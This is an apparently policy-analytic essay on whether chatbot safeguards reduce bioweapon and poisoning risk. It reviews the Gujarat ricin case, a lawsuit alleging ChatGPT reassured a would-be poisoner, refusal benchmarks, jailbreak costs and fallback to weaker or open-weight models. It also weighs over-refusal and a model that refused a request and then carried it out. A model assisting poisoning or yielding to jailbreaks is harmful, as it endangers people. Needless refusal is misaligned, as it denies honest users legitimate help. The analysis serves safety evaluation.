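On 7 November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat acted on a tip-off and stopped a car driven by a 35-year-old doctor from Hyderabad. They found three pistols and accused him of making the poison ricin for a branch of the Islamic State, according to ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* (2025). They also arrested two men from Uttar Pradesh. (The New York Times dates the doctor's arrest to August, but Indian reports, including one from the state broadcaster, put it in November.)

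An investigator told ThePrint that the doctor had not finished making the poison. Police did not yet know how pure it was or how the group planned to use it. But by May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency had charged all three men with conspiring to carry out mass poisoning in public places, according to News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) and South First's *NIA files charges against three including Hyderabad doctor over bioterrorism conspiracy*.

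A special court refused the doctor bail in August. According to *અમદાવાદ*, a Gujarati news report (Chavda, 2026), the judge reasoned that a doctor could not be unaware of how dangerous ricin is, and that setting up a laboratory at home and traveling with an unlicensed pistol pointed to malicious intent. The arrests, charges and bail ruling are established facts, but the plot is still an allegation because a decision on bail is not a finding of guilt.

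The evidence about chatbots is thinner. A lead investigator told the Times that the doctor had sought advice on his preparations from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) says that he used ChatGPT and search engines to research materials and where to get them. But Indago sells software that drafts intelligence reports, and it produced this one from Indian press coverage largely to demonstrate the software. It spent 20 minutes on drafting and did not edit the text. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, calls the case an early example of a plotter using AI, but relies on Indago for that. None of the three reports on the charges and the bail ruling mentions a chatbot.

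The most detailed help seems to have come from a person. Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat ATS foils Hyderabad doctor’s bio-terror plot disguised as business trip* reports that chats recovered from the suspects' phones contained detailed instructions sent from Pakistan. If so, a refusal from ChatGPT would probably have made little difference. The doctor apparently still thought it worthwhile to ask a chatbot, as did the scientists in Anthropic's cases.

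OpenAI told the Times that, based on public reports, the doctor had sought information already accessible online. Google said it did not have enough information to comment. OpenAI may well be right, but its answer describes what the doctor sought, not what ChatGPT told him. It also cites press coverage, although the company would normally have had its own record of the conversations.

### Hundreds of users asking about poisons and weapons

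The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 July 2026 that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes the Journal's account, which drew on current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and bioweapons researchers. The instructions were simple enough for a high school student to follow, and experts in biology and terrorism who later reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers "deadly accurate," according to people familiar with the matter.

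OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. The company banned the users but did not notify the authorities, and said it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible.

Other summaries of the Journal's investigation differ on details that affect how alarming it sounds. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) implies that ChatGPT gave all these users detailed, workable answers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says only some received step-by-step guides. Pearl dates the questions to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder says they came from that summer onward.

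This is the closest thing to a public count of dangerous requests, but it can't be used as N in the formula, the number of attempts at an attack. People ask about poisons out of curiosity, for a novel or to see what the chatbot will do, and OpenAI may have missed others who were serious. The users it caught were a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions using ChatGPT at the time. The experts judged the answers accurate, but so is a good toxicology textbook, so their verdict doesn't settle how much the answers helped.

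The Journal's findings about OpenAI's own judgment are harder to dismiss. According to The Decoder, the company internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. OpenAI lowered the rating that fall, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse requests too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

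No federal law required OpenAI to report the users. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days, according to CybersecAsia. It isn't clear that a user's question would count as an incident.

A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 shows the risk of banning a user without taking further action. OpenAI had already banned the 18-year-old attacker but had not told the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning." Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the attacker opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. A banned user who asked about poisons could do the same.

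### The transcripts given to The New York Times

In April 2026 The New York Times described more than a dozen conversations it had received from scientists who test chatbots for dangerous answers. It showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One of them, Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thought some of the chatbots' ideas for spreading infection were "remarkably creative and realistic."

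David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased chatbot for a company he would not name. It gave him parts of a plan for an attack, "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. The company then added some safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient. Google's Deep Research tool gave another scientist, who asked to remain anonymous, an 8,000-word protocol for making a virus. The protocol contained errors, but the scientist thought it could still have considerably helped someone with malicious intent.

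The transcripts prove that the safeguards let through answers that specialists found alarming. They can't show how much a novice would have gained, because specialists asked the questions and nobody tried to find equivalent material with a search engine. The Times also withheld the sensitive details, for good reason, so readers can't check whether those details were already public.

### The Charlotte lawsuit

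On 5 November 2026 James Gates, of Charlotte, North Carolina, sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him as their marriage broke down. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* identifies the case as *Gates v. OpenAI Inc.*, number CGC-26-641965, in San Francisco County. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* reports that the complaint concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired.

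Gates says he fell violently ill and later found a handwritten note listing substances and doses, with a reminder to log out of ChatGPT. Police charged his wife with attempted murder and food contamination in 2025. Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026 because they could not prove an "overt act" and investigators had too little physical and medical evidence, according to KNST AM 790's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). No court has found that anyone poisoned Gates or that ChatGPT contributed to a crime.

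OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to law enforcement. In the statement Daily Pioneer quotes, it did not say that the information in the chatbot's answers was public. In other pending lawsuits over violence and mental health, chatbot companies have argued that a chatbot's output is protected speech not covered by product liability law, and have denied direct responsibility for users' crimes. Neither argument depends on whether the information was publicly available.

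An alleged attempt to poison one person is far from the mass-casualty attacks that biology safeguards are meant to prevent. But the complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave the wife reassurance, which doesn't depend on secret facts and which reference books on poisons don't provide. It says the chatbot reinforced her suspicions of her husband and, when she asked whether a poison would show up in an autopsy, told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason."

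### What the developers answered

OpenAI had used the public-information defense well before the ricin case. In January 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT about explosives and how to evade the police. OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had given him information publicly available online, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

The developers' replies since then fall into several kinds, which news coverage often runs together.

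| Developer | Subject | Reply | Type of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Las Vegas explosion | The information was already public, and ChatGPT gave warnings | Already accessible |
| OpenAI | Gujarat case | The doctor sought information already accessible online | Already accessible |
| Google | Gemini chats about threats to livestock and other subjects | The information was public and not harmful, and the model was an earlier one | Already accessible; older model |
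| Google | The 8,000-word virus protocol | The newest models would no longer answer | Older model |
| Anthropic | Claude's answer about a new toxin | Plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need to act | Not enough to act on |
| OpenAI | One ChatGPT transcript | It did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm" | Not enough to act on |
| OpenAI | The Journal's investigation | It can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information | Monitoring |
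| OpenAI | Charlotte lawsuit | It banned the user and gave information to the police | Monitoring |

All three companies also told the Times that the chats it had seen were not detailed enough to let someone cause harm. Alexe summarizes the replies as saying the examples don't meaningfully increase an *untrained* person's ability to do harm. OpenAI's statement was broader, referring to "someone's ability," but it addressed a single example.

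Each defense needs different evidence. To show that information was already accessible, a company has to point to another source that would have served the same user. To show that an answer was not enough to act on, it needs experts to say what was missing and how hard the gap would be to fill. A published recipe could be accessible elsewhere and still be enough to act on, while a vague description of an unpublished discovery could be neither.

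Saying that an answer came from an older model suggests, if anything, that the answer wasn't harmless, because a company has little reason to make a new model refuse harmless requests. This defense works only if people can no longer use the old model, and the Times found that they often can. When Claude refused to discuss a threat to agriculture, it suggested switching to an earlier version, which then discussed the threat in some detail. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said this fallback was intentional because older models are less likely to provide harmful information.

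### Does the defense hold up?

The public-information defense usually concerns a single answer, but someone planning an attack would need many. Suppose a task requires 20 published facts, and a novice has a 90 percent chance of finding and recognizing each one. The chance of getting all 20 is only about 12 percent (0.9^20). If a chatbot raised the chance for each fact to 97 percent, the chance of getting all 20 would rise to about 54 percent. A spokesperson could truthfully say that every answer was already online, even though the chatbot had made the novice more than four times as likely to collect the full set.

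(The numbers are invented, and they assume that the novice needs every fact and that success with one doesn't affect the others.)

Alexe questioned a chatbot about a virus and found that its answers were broadly consistent with the published literature and fell short of a usable protocol. Alexe thinks the danger is that chatbots gather legitimate knowledge in one place and help people with some background organize it and check whether a plan is feasible. The chatbot Relman questioned went further by raising points he had not asked about.

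This benefit may be small. In the Active Site trial, chatbots made no detectable difference to how many novices completed the core laboratory work. The objection that the defense ignores the conversation as a whole is fair, but it doesn't prove that the conversation added much.

The defense is also hard to reconcile with the companies' own safeguards. In one of Kevin Esvelt's transcripts, ChatGPT declined a request because the result would be "too easy to repurpose for harm," but then carried it out. OpenAI's spokesperson said the example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm. Either ChatGPT had no good reason to refuse, or the spokesperson was playing down a failure.

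OpenAI could reply that its models refuse some harmless requests on purpose, to leave a safety margin. Sanderford said Anthropic does this, accepting "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution." That reply would make the two positions compatible, but OpenAI would be admitting that some of its refusals inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone.

A developer can also believe, without contradicting itself, that a model is dangerous overall and that a particular answer was not. OpenAI's high-risk rating applied to everything GPT-5 could do, whereas OpenAI's reply about the Gujarat doctor applied to one user. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 could give significant uplift doesn't mean that every answer would. A company contradicts itself only when it says that an answer was harmless because the information was public, and also says that blocking the same answer makes people safer.

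Google told the Times that Esvelt's livestock chats contained public, harmless information, and that its newest models would refuse the "more serious" requests, including the one for the virus protocol. These may be two categories, with the public-information defense covering only the milder one. But Google gave no rule for telling them apart beyond saying that its biology experts had reviewed the chats.

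Companies could test this defense by giving the user's original question to people of similar background who have only a search engine, and measuring how long they take to find an equally complete and reliable answer. The participants should not see the chatbot's answer first. If most of them succeeded within an hour, the company would have a strong case. The defense would be weak if they took weeks or settled on a wrong answer, because the information would be published but hard to find.

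### The best case for it

If a quick search gives the user the same help, d is zero and refusing achieves nothing. A refusal still turns away students, doctors, novelists and worried parents who could read the same facts in an encyclopedia.

An Indian defense institute cited by Alexe counts more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the perpetrators made crude preparations of very low purity. People could easily look up ricin during those decades, so a lack of basic information doesn't seem to have been what stopped them. A chatbot that repeats such information adds little, though one that helped correct a plotter's mistakes might add more.

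Pearl makes the same argument about a case outside biology. Members of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, practiced a lot, and used the motorcycles in an attack. A reputable book on off-road riding would probably have helped them too. Pearl concludes that reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models for now, but expects that to change as the models improve.

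The defense is therefore strongest for a short, factual answer about a well-known substance, and weaker for a long exchange in which the chatbot selects, plans and corrects. It also depends on search engines remaining separate from chatbots. The Gujarat investigator named AI-powered Google searches alongside ChatGPT. If a search engine's AI writes the answer at the top of the page, a company can't use a matching search result to prove that its chatbot added nothing.

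### How the law treats public information

California has written a version of the defense into law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ways listed in the law include expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon.

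The definition excludes risks from information a model produces if that information is otherwise "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This exclusion is narrower than the defense spokespeople offer. Twenty facts scattered across twenty papers are arguably not substantially similar in form to one organized explanation. A developer also can't claim the exclusion by showing that a rival chatbot, a downloadable model or an AI-written search summary would have given the same answer.

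The exclusion refers to "information," but the risk it qualifies is expert-level *assistance*. Troubleshooting someone's failed experiment over several weeks might count as assistance even if each fact came from a textbook, though a developer could argue otherwise. The exclusion only limits which risks count as catastrophic under SB 53. It doesn't give OpenAI immunity from a private lawsuit like Gates's or stop a company from blocking public information.

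SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have excluded harm from information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than the AI models it covered. Under that wording, a developer could not easily have relied on an obscure virology paper that only specialists could find or understand. SB 53 dropped the requirement that an ordinary person be able to access the information, but added a requirement that the public version be in a similar form.

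Older American laws differ on whether it matters that information is already public. Export rules generally don't apply to technology already published without restrictions on its further distribution. But a federal criminal statute forbids teaching someone to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or giving out information on how to make them, with the intent that it be used in a violent federal crime. It also forbids teaching a particular person if the teacher knows that person intends such a crime. The statute has no exception for published information, so a chemist who knowingly coached a bomber could not escape liability by showing that the instructions were in a library.

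A chatbot is not a person under that statute, and a company that runs one for hundreds of millions of people seldom knows what any of them intends. But users sometimes reveal their purpose in the conversation. When they do, the public-information defense is much less persuasive, because a refusal or a report to the police could matter even if everything the user asked for was already online.

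## How often the safeguards hold

The factor b in the formula is the share of attempts relying on a guarded model in which the safeguard blocks the attacker. Nobody can observe b directly, because would-be attackers don't take part in studies. Researchers have instead measured how often models refuse dangerous questions asked plainly, and how long an expert needs to get past the safeguards.

### Refusing a plain question

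The broadest comparison of refusals seems to be *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test from SecureBio, the biosecurity group that helped run the 2025 study of novices on computer tasks. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions, which are divided into three sets. The first has 249 questions about the most dangerous material, which SecureBio thinks no ordinary user should get. The second has 149 questions about dual-use research, which SecureBio would open to verified scientists. The third has 144 harmless questions that a model should answer, although many come close to restricted topics.

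Marshall and colleagues put each question to 52 models ten times. If the developer's filter didn't stop the exchange, three AI models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for, but nobody checked whether the information was correct. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, while vague background in place of the requested detail counted as a refusal.

On the 398 questions that models should refuse, the rates ran from 5.6 percent to 96.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, and eight of Anthropic's larger models exceeded 90 percent. Most of OpenAI's GPT-5 models refused between two thirds and three quarters. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused only about a tenth, and its Gemini 3 models roughly half. (No open-weight model reached 50 percent.)

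The rates also change over time. On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated their May test on four closed models.

| Model | Refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini's gain came as the share of its refusals made by a filter outside the model rose from none in May to almost all in July. Users would have had no obvious way to know that the protection had changed. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, scores can shift from one day to the next, so any single score may hold only for the day it was measured.

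SecureBio found that OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 66 percent of high-risk questions and answered 99 percent of safe ones. Despite the title of its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio ran this part after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group in June 2026. The tests before release measured what the model could do with OpenAI's content filters switched off.

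OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports much better results. Even without its filters, Sol avoids unsafe answers to 94.3 percent of the most severe biology prompts, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 95.8 percent. The monitoring system around the model caught 94.8 percent of a separate set of difficult biology cases. If the model and the monitoring system failed independently, about 0.3 percent of dangerous requests would get past both, yet SecureBio got answers to a third of its questions.

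Part of the gap probably comes from a disagreement about what is dangerous. OpenAI grades its models against its own policy, and SecureBio grades them against a list of topics it drew up with other biosecurity groups. OpenAI may have decided to allow some of the answers that SecureBio counts as failures. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a question that seems innocent may get past both the model and the monitor. OpenAI trains the two separately to make shared mistakes less likely.

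Mistakes cluster by topic. One topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name, accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the questions that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it. A model can therefore have a refusal rate of 95 percent and still offer almost no protection against an attacker who needs help with one particular subject.

Yes-or-no scoring also hides cases where a model partly helps. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with the same framing but different levels of biological risk. Half of the 18 leading models they tested hedged but partly helped with dual-use requests.

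The rates drop when a model has to notice the danger by itself. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 46 research tasks that each contained a concealed hazard. The 16 agent configurations refused between 1 and 62 percent of the tasks. This matters for the trained scientists discussed earlier, because their requests tend to look like ordinary research.

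### Resisting someone who keeps trying

BioTIER doesn't test jailbreaks. Its rates describe people who ask openly and accept the answer, so they may be accurate for a curious teenager but not for someone planning mass murder. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement for Fable 5 that the safeguards have to withstand sustained and sophisticated attempts to get around them.

Some jailbreaks work on a single request, but a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. A model that refuses 95 percent of forbidden requests when they are asked plainly might refuse almost none from someone who has a universal jailbreak, so taking a few points off the refusal rate doesn't account for the risk. The useful measurement is how much time, money or skill it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

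The longest public record of safeguard tests comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release. In its first published tests, in 2024, four leading models gave harmful answers in 90 to 100 percent of cases when researchers repeated basic attacks five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the safeguards of the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. By the time of that report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

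The 40-fold increase is based on just two systems, which the institute doesn't name and which may come from different companies. The institute also found large differences between companies at about the same date, so some of the increase could reflect who built the later system rather than general progress. The seven-hour figure is for an expert, and the institute thinks a novice would need far longer.

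Biology is the best-defended subject. Davies, a researcher at the institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that experts needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute found that a model's capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack. The strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into them. Poor safeguards are therefore at least partly a company's choice, which weakens the argument that filters can't work in principle.

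Companies also hire professional testers and pay outsiders, through bug bounties, to find weaknesses. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that by January 2026, more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts had not produced a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defenses. Testers did find narrower jailbreaks.

Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours, but they might have found one with more time. If testers find such jailbreaks at a steady random rate, a run that long without success has at least a 5 percent chance of happening when the average time to find one is about 570 hours or more. That is still much longer than seven hours. However, the two figures come from different testers who defined success differently, and a new technique could suddenly make the old rate irrelevant. The figures are therefore better evidence that jailbreaks have become harder to find than of how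 much harder.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models. It estimated what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to find.

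These prices cover chemical, biological and cyber requests combined. They also assume an attacker who relies on automated software. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the software did. FAR.AI calls its results a floor, because a model that withstood its attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

Refusal rates can be badly misleading, because a model that refuses more dangerous questions can still be much cheaper to break. In July, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5 percent of BioTIER's dangerous questions and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 percent, but Sol would cost at least 45 times as much to break. Google seems to have set stricter limits but defended them less well. How strict the limits are matters most for stopping casual users, while stopping determined users depends mostly on how hard the limits are to break.

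Newer models may do better. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges. The overview gives no percentage for biology. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test itself, and the result may not carry over to other subjects. The UK institute broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing that the system card describes, often within hours. News reports about such results seldom mention which subject was tested.

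### One answer or a whole project

Most published failures, including the transcripts that scientists gave to The New York Times, are single answers or conversations. Developers reply that an attacker would need much more. OpenAI writes that it is "less concerned about a single model response bypassing one defensive layer" because it thinks an attacker would need repeated help with problems as they came up.

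Suppose a project needs answers to 20 dangerous questions. A model that refuses 95 percent of them would answer about one, and a model that refuses 66 percent would answer about seven. Neither model would give the attacker a complete set, though each would give at least one dangerous answer that a journalist could print. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker might get all 20. The institute found that information extracted this way was nearly as accurate as information from a similar model without safeguards.

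Calling safeguards security theater means claiming that attackers are about as well off with them as without them. A stray answer doesn't put attackers in that position, so the better test is whether they can get reliable help across a project. Anthropic has begun to make a similar distinction with a draft scale of jailbreak severity. Its system card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, though that passage is about cybersecurity.

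The expert times look less impressive for a long project, though. The hypothetical novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case needs ten weeks, or about 400 working hours, with a model that has no safeguards. An extra seven hours would lengthen that by less than 2 percent. Safeguards would hardly matter to a skilled person who could break them once and then work undisturbed. They matter more if the developer notices and fixes the weakness, or closes the account, and the attacker has to start again. OpenAI can also apply stricter limits to users it has flagged.

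The defense that one answer isn't enough also holds best for novices, who need help with nearly everything. But in the earlier example, most of the filter's benefit came from partly trained people who were good at every step but one. Such a person might need only a handful of answers, all on the same subject, and that subject could happen to be the one the filters miss.

Single answers are also getting longer. A reply as long as the 8,000-word protocol from Google's Deep Research tool contains information that once would have taken a long series of questions to get. As models do more work per request, a count of leaked answers will understate how much an attacker gets from each one.

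### Weaker models beside the guarded ones

Developers usually still sell older and smaller models, which often refuse much less than their newest ones. In BioTIER, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1 percent of the dangerous questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1 percent, while their larger contemporaries and successors refused over 90 percent. GPT-5 mini refused 46.9 percent and the full-size GPT-5 refused 73.4 percent. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap among Claude models to Anthropic's policy of reserving the strictest protections for its most capable models.

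A user whom Opus turns away can put the same question to Sonnet 4, from the same company, and will probably get an answer. This fallback makes more sense if the danger lies in the quality of the help than if it lies in the information itself. Anthropic says it falls back to earlier models because it considers them less likely to provide harmful information. Since Sonnet 4 is far more willing to answer than newer models, that reason can be right only if Sonnet 4 knows less or reasons less well.

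There is some evidence that confining people to weaker models limits the help they get. In Anthropic's misuse report, the classifiers had confined the bird flu scientist to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the scientist got mostly clerical help from them. But in Anthropic's small 2025 planning trial, people using Sonnet 4 outscored those without it, so a weak model can still be useful to a novice.

Automatically sending blocked requests to another model is different from letting users choose a model themselves. When Fable 5 launched, its cyber classifiers sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 then performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so the fallback had removed the newer model's advantage, as Anthropic intended. If blocked biology requests also went to Opus 4.8, they reached a model that itself refuses 95 percent of BioTIER's dangerous questions.

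Although Opus 4.8 is the weaker model, Marshall and colleagues note that Anthropic gave it strict protections because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Each new generation also turns the previous one into the fallback, so the help available after a block keeps improving. A developer that compared the fallback only with its newest model could fail to notice when the fallback had become dangerous enough to need the same protection.

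If the filter blocks an attempt and the user moves to a weaker model, the block still counts toward b in the formula. The move raises s if the weaker model is an equal substitute. The same applies to switching companies. In July, the four closed models that Marshall and colleagues retested answered around 60 percent of the dangerous questions between them, and Opus 4.8 answered none that the others hadn't. Its refusals were almost perfectly consistent, but someone with subscriptions to the other three could still get answers to most of the questions.

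### A rough value for b

The earlier examples assumed that the filter blocked 80 percent of attempts overall, or 90 percent of novices and 30 percent of trained scientists. For novices who ask plainly and use one of the best-guarded models, 90 percent seems reasonable and could be low, since they would need many answers and get few. For most other models, 90 percent is too high. No published test shows whether filters would stop as many as 30 percent of people who are skilled at jailbreaking and have weeks to try, because testers usually stop once they have broken in and nobody bans them for trying.

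The overall value depends heavily on how many attackers ask plainly and how many keep trying. Suppose a strong filter blocks 95 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. If 70 percent of attackers ask plainly, b is about 0.73. If only 30 percent do, it is about 0.43. With the other factors as in the original example, the number of attacks averted falls from 0.145 a year to 0.085. The filter would then still provide more than half the benefit, even though persistent attackers usually get past it.

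The value of b would fall to 0.02, as the jailbreak criticism requires, only if almost every attacker were persistent and successful. The evidence doesn't support that for the best-defended models, where universal jailbreaks now seem to take an expert many hours or thousands of dollars. A value that low is much more plausible for a model like Grok 4.5, whose safeguards FAR.AI broke for $58 in every subject it tested. A would-be attacker who knew to look for such a model would need little persistence.

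OpenAI and Anthropic probably have better evidence than any benchmark. Both investigate accounts that seek dangerous biological help, so they could count how many of those users got substantial assistance before the company stopped them. OpenAI has banned hundreds of users for asking about poisons and biological weapons. If it published the share who had received step-by-step guides, outsiders could estimate b from people who actually tried, though the estimate would leave out everyone OpenAI never noticed.

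## Unguarded models that anyone can download

A perfect filter would still prevent few attacks if the people it blocked could download a model that was just as good. SecureBio makes nearly the same point about its own test results, warning that even the most robust safeguards "offer little practical security" if highly capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. This warning is about s in the formula, the share of blocked attackers who find an equal substitute.

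Open-weight models "come with no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*), because people can keep copying the files whatever the developer later decides. When someone runs a copy privately, no company can read the questions, close the account or call the police. A license can forbid misuse but does little to prevent it. Meta's license prohibited military uses, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. People with the files can also remove a model's refusals. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports hundreds of copies of one OpenAI model without its safeguards.

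### What open models will answer

Most open-weight models refuse little, even when unaltered. In the BioTIER tests by Marshall and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest refusal rate, at 47.1 percent of the dangerous questions. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused 33.4 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1, another Chinese model, answered 379 of the 398 questions. Using six models instead of one raised the total only to 388, so an attacker would gain little by trying several.

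Reflection AI reports that Beam, a newer model it released in November 2026, refused 64.6 percent of the prompts on BioTIER, the second-highest rate among 13 open-weight models. SecureBio's finding that even the best refused less than half is now out of date. But Reflection ran the test itself and used different AI models as graders, so its scores may not be comparable to SecureBio's.

Government institutes have published little about biology in Chinese models. The main exception is a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more relevant detail than American ones. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct. It tested only the version with refusals intact, and describes its results as a lower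 bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI and its British counterpart also assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concerns hacking.

Developers' own tests give a better idea of what these models know. On a 200-question test of molecular biology, Reflection AI measured 59.3 percent for Kimi K3, 59 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and 48.5 percent for Beam. A score of 33 percent beats the median expert. In the 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, closed models working alone scored 49.2 percent on a similar test. The best open-weight models therefore seem to know more routine laboratory biology than the closed models of mid-2025, which the Active Site trial used. A downloaded model could probably now give someone whatever modest help the trial's novices got from a chatbot.

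### How far behind they are

Defenders of filters can reply that the newest closed models offer more than that. SecureBio puts their lead at around four months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found an average lead of four months since January 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate on the same index put the average at three months.

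The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag keeps growing until someone releases a better open model, so by December 3 it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

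Other methods give longer lags. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about equal to a closed model from December 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests they have seen.

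These figures measure general ability, and a model could be further behind in virology than in programming, or less far. They also measure only the gap to the newest models. In May 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make a weapon. Opus 4 scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6. If models became dangerous at about Opus 4's level, and if general ability is a fair guide to ability in biology, people have been able to download a dangerous model for months.

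### What a blocked attacker loses

A model that is four months behind may restore most of the help a filter withholds, but not all of it. One can account for this by multiplying the share of blocked attackers who switch to an open-weight model by the share of the lost help that the model restores. If 70 percent of blocked novices switch and get back 80 percent of the help, the effective value of s is 0.56, close to the 0.6 in the original example. If 95 percent of trained scientists switch and get back 90 percent, it is about 0.86. To reach the critics' 0.98, almost all blocked attackers would have to switch and get back almost all of the help.

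Hardware limits the first share. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. CAISI ran the smaller GLM-5.2 on data-center chips. Someone without such equipment could use a company that hosts open models, but the company might be able to monitor the conversations, an exception that *The Open-Weight Problem* also allows for. Smaller models need much less equipment, though they usually contain less knowledge.

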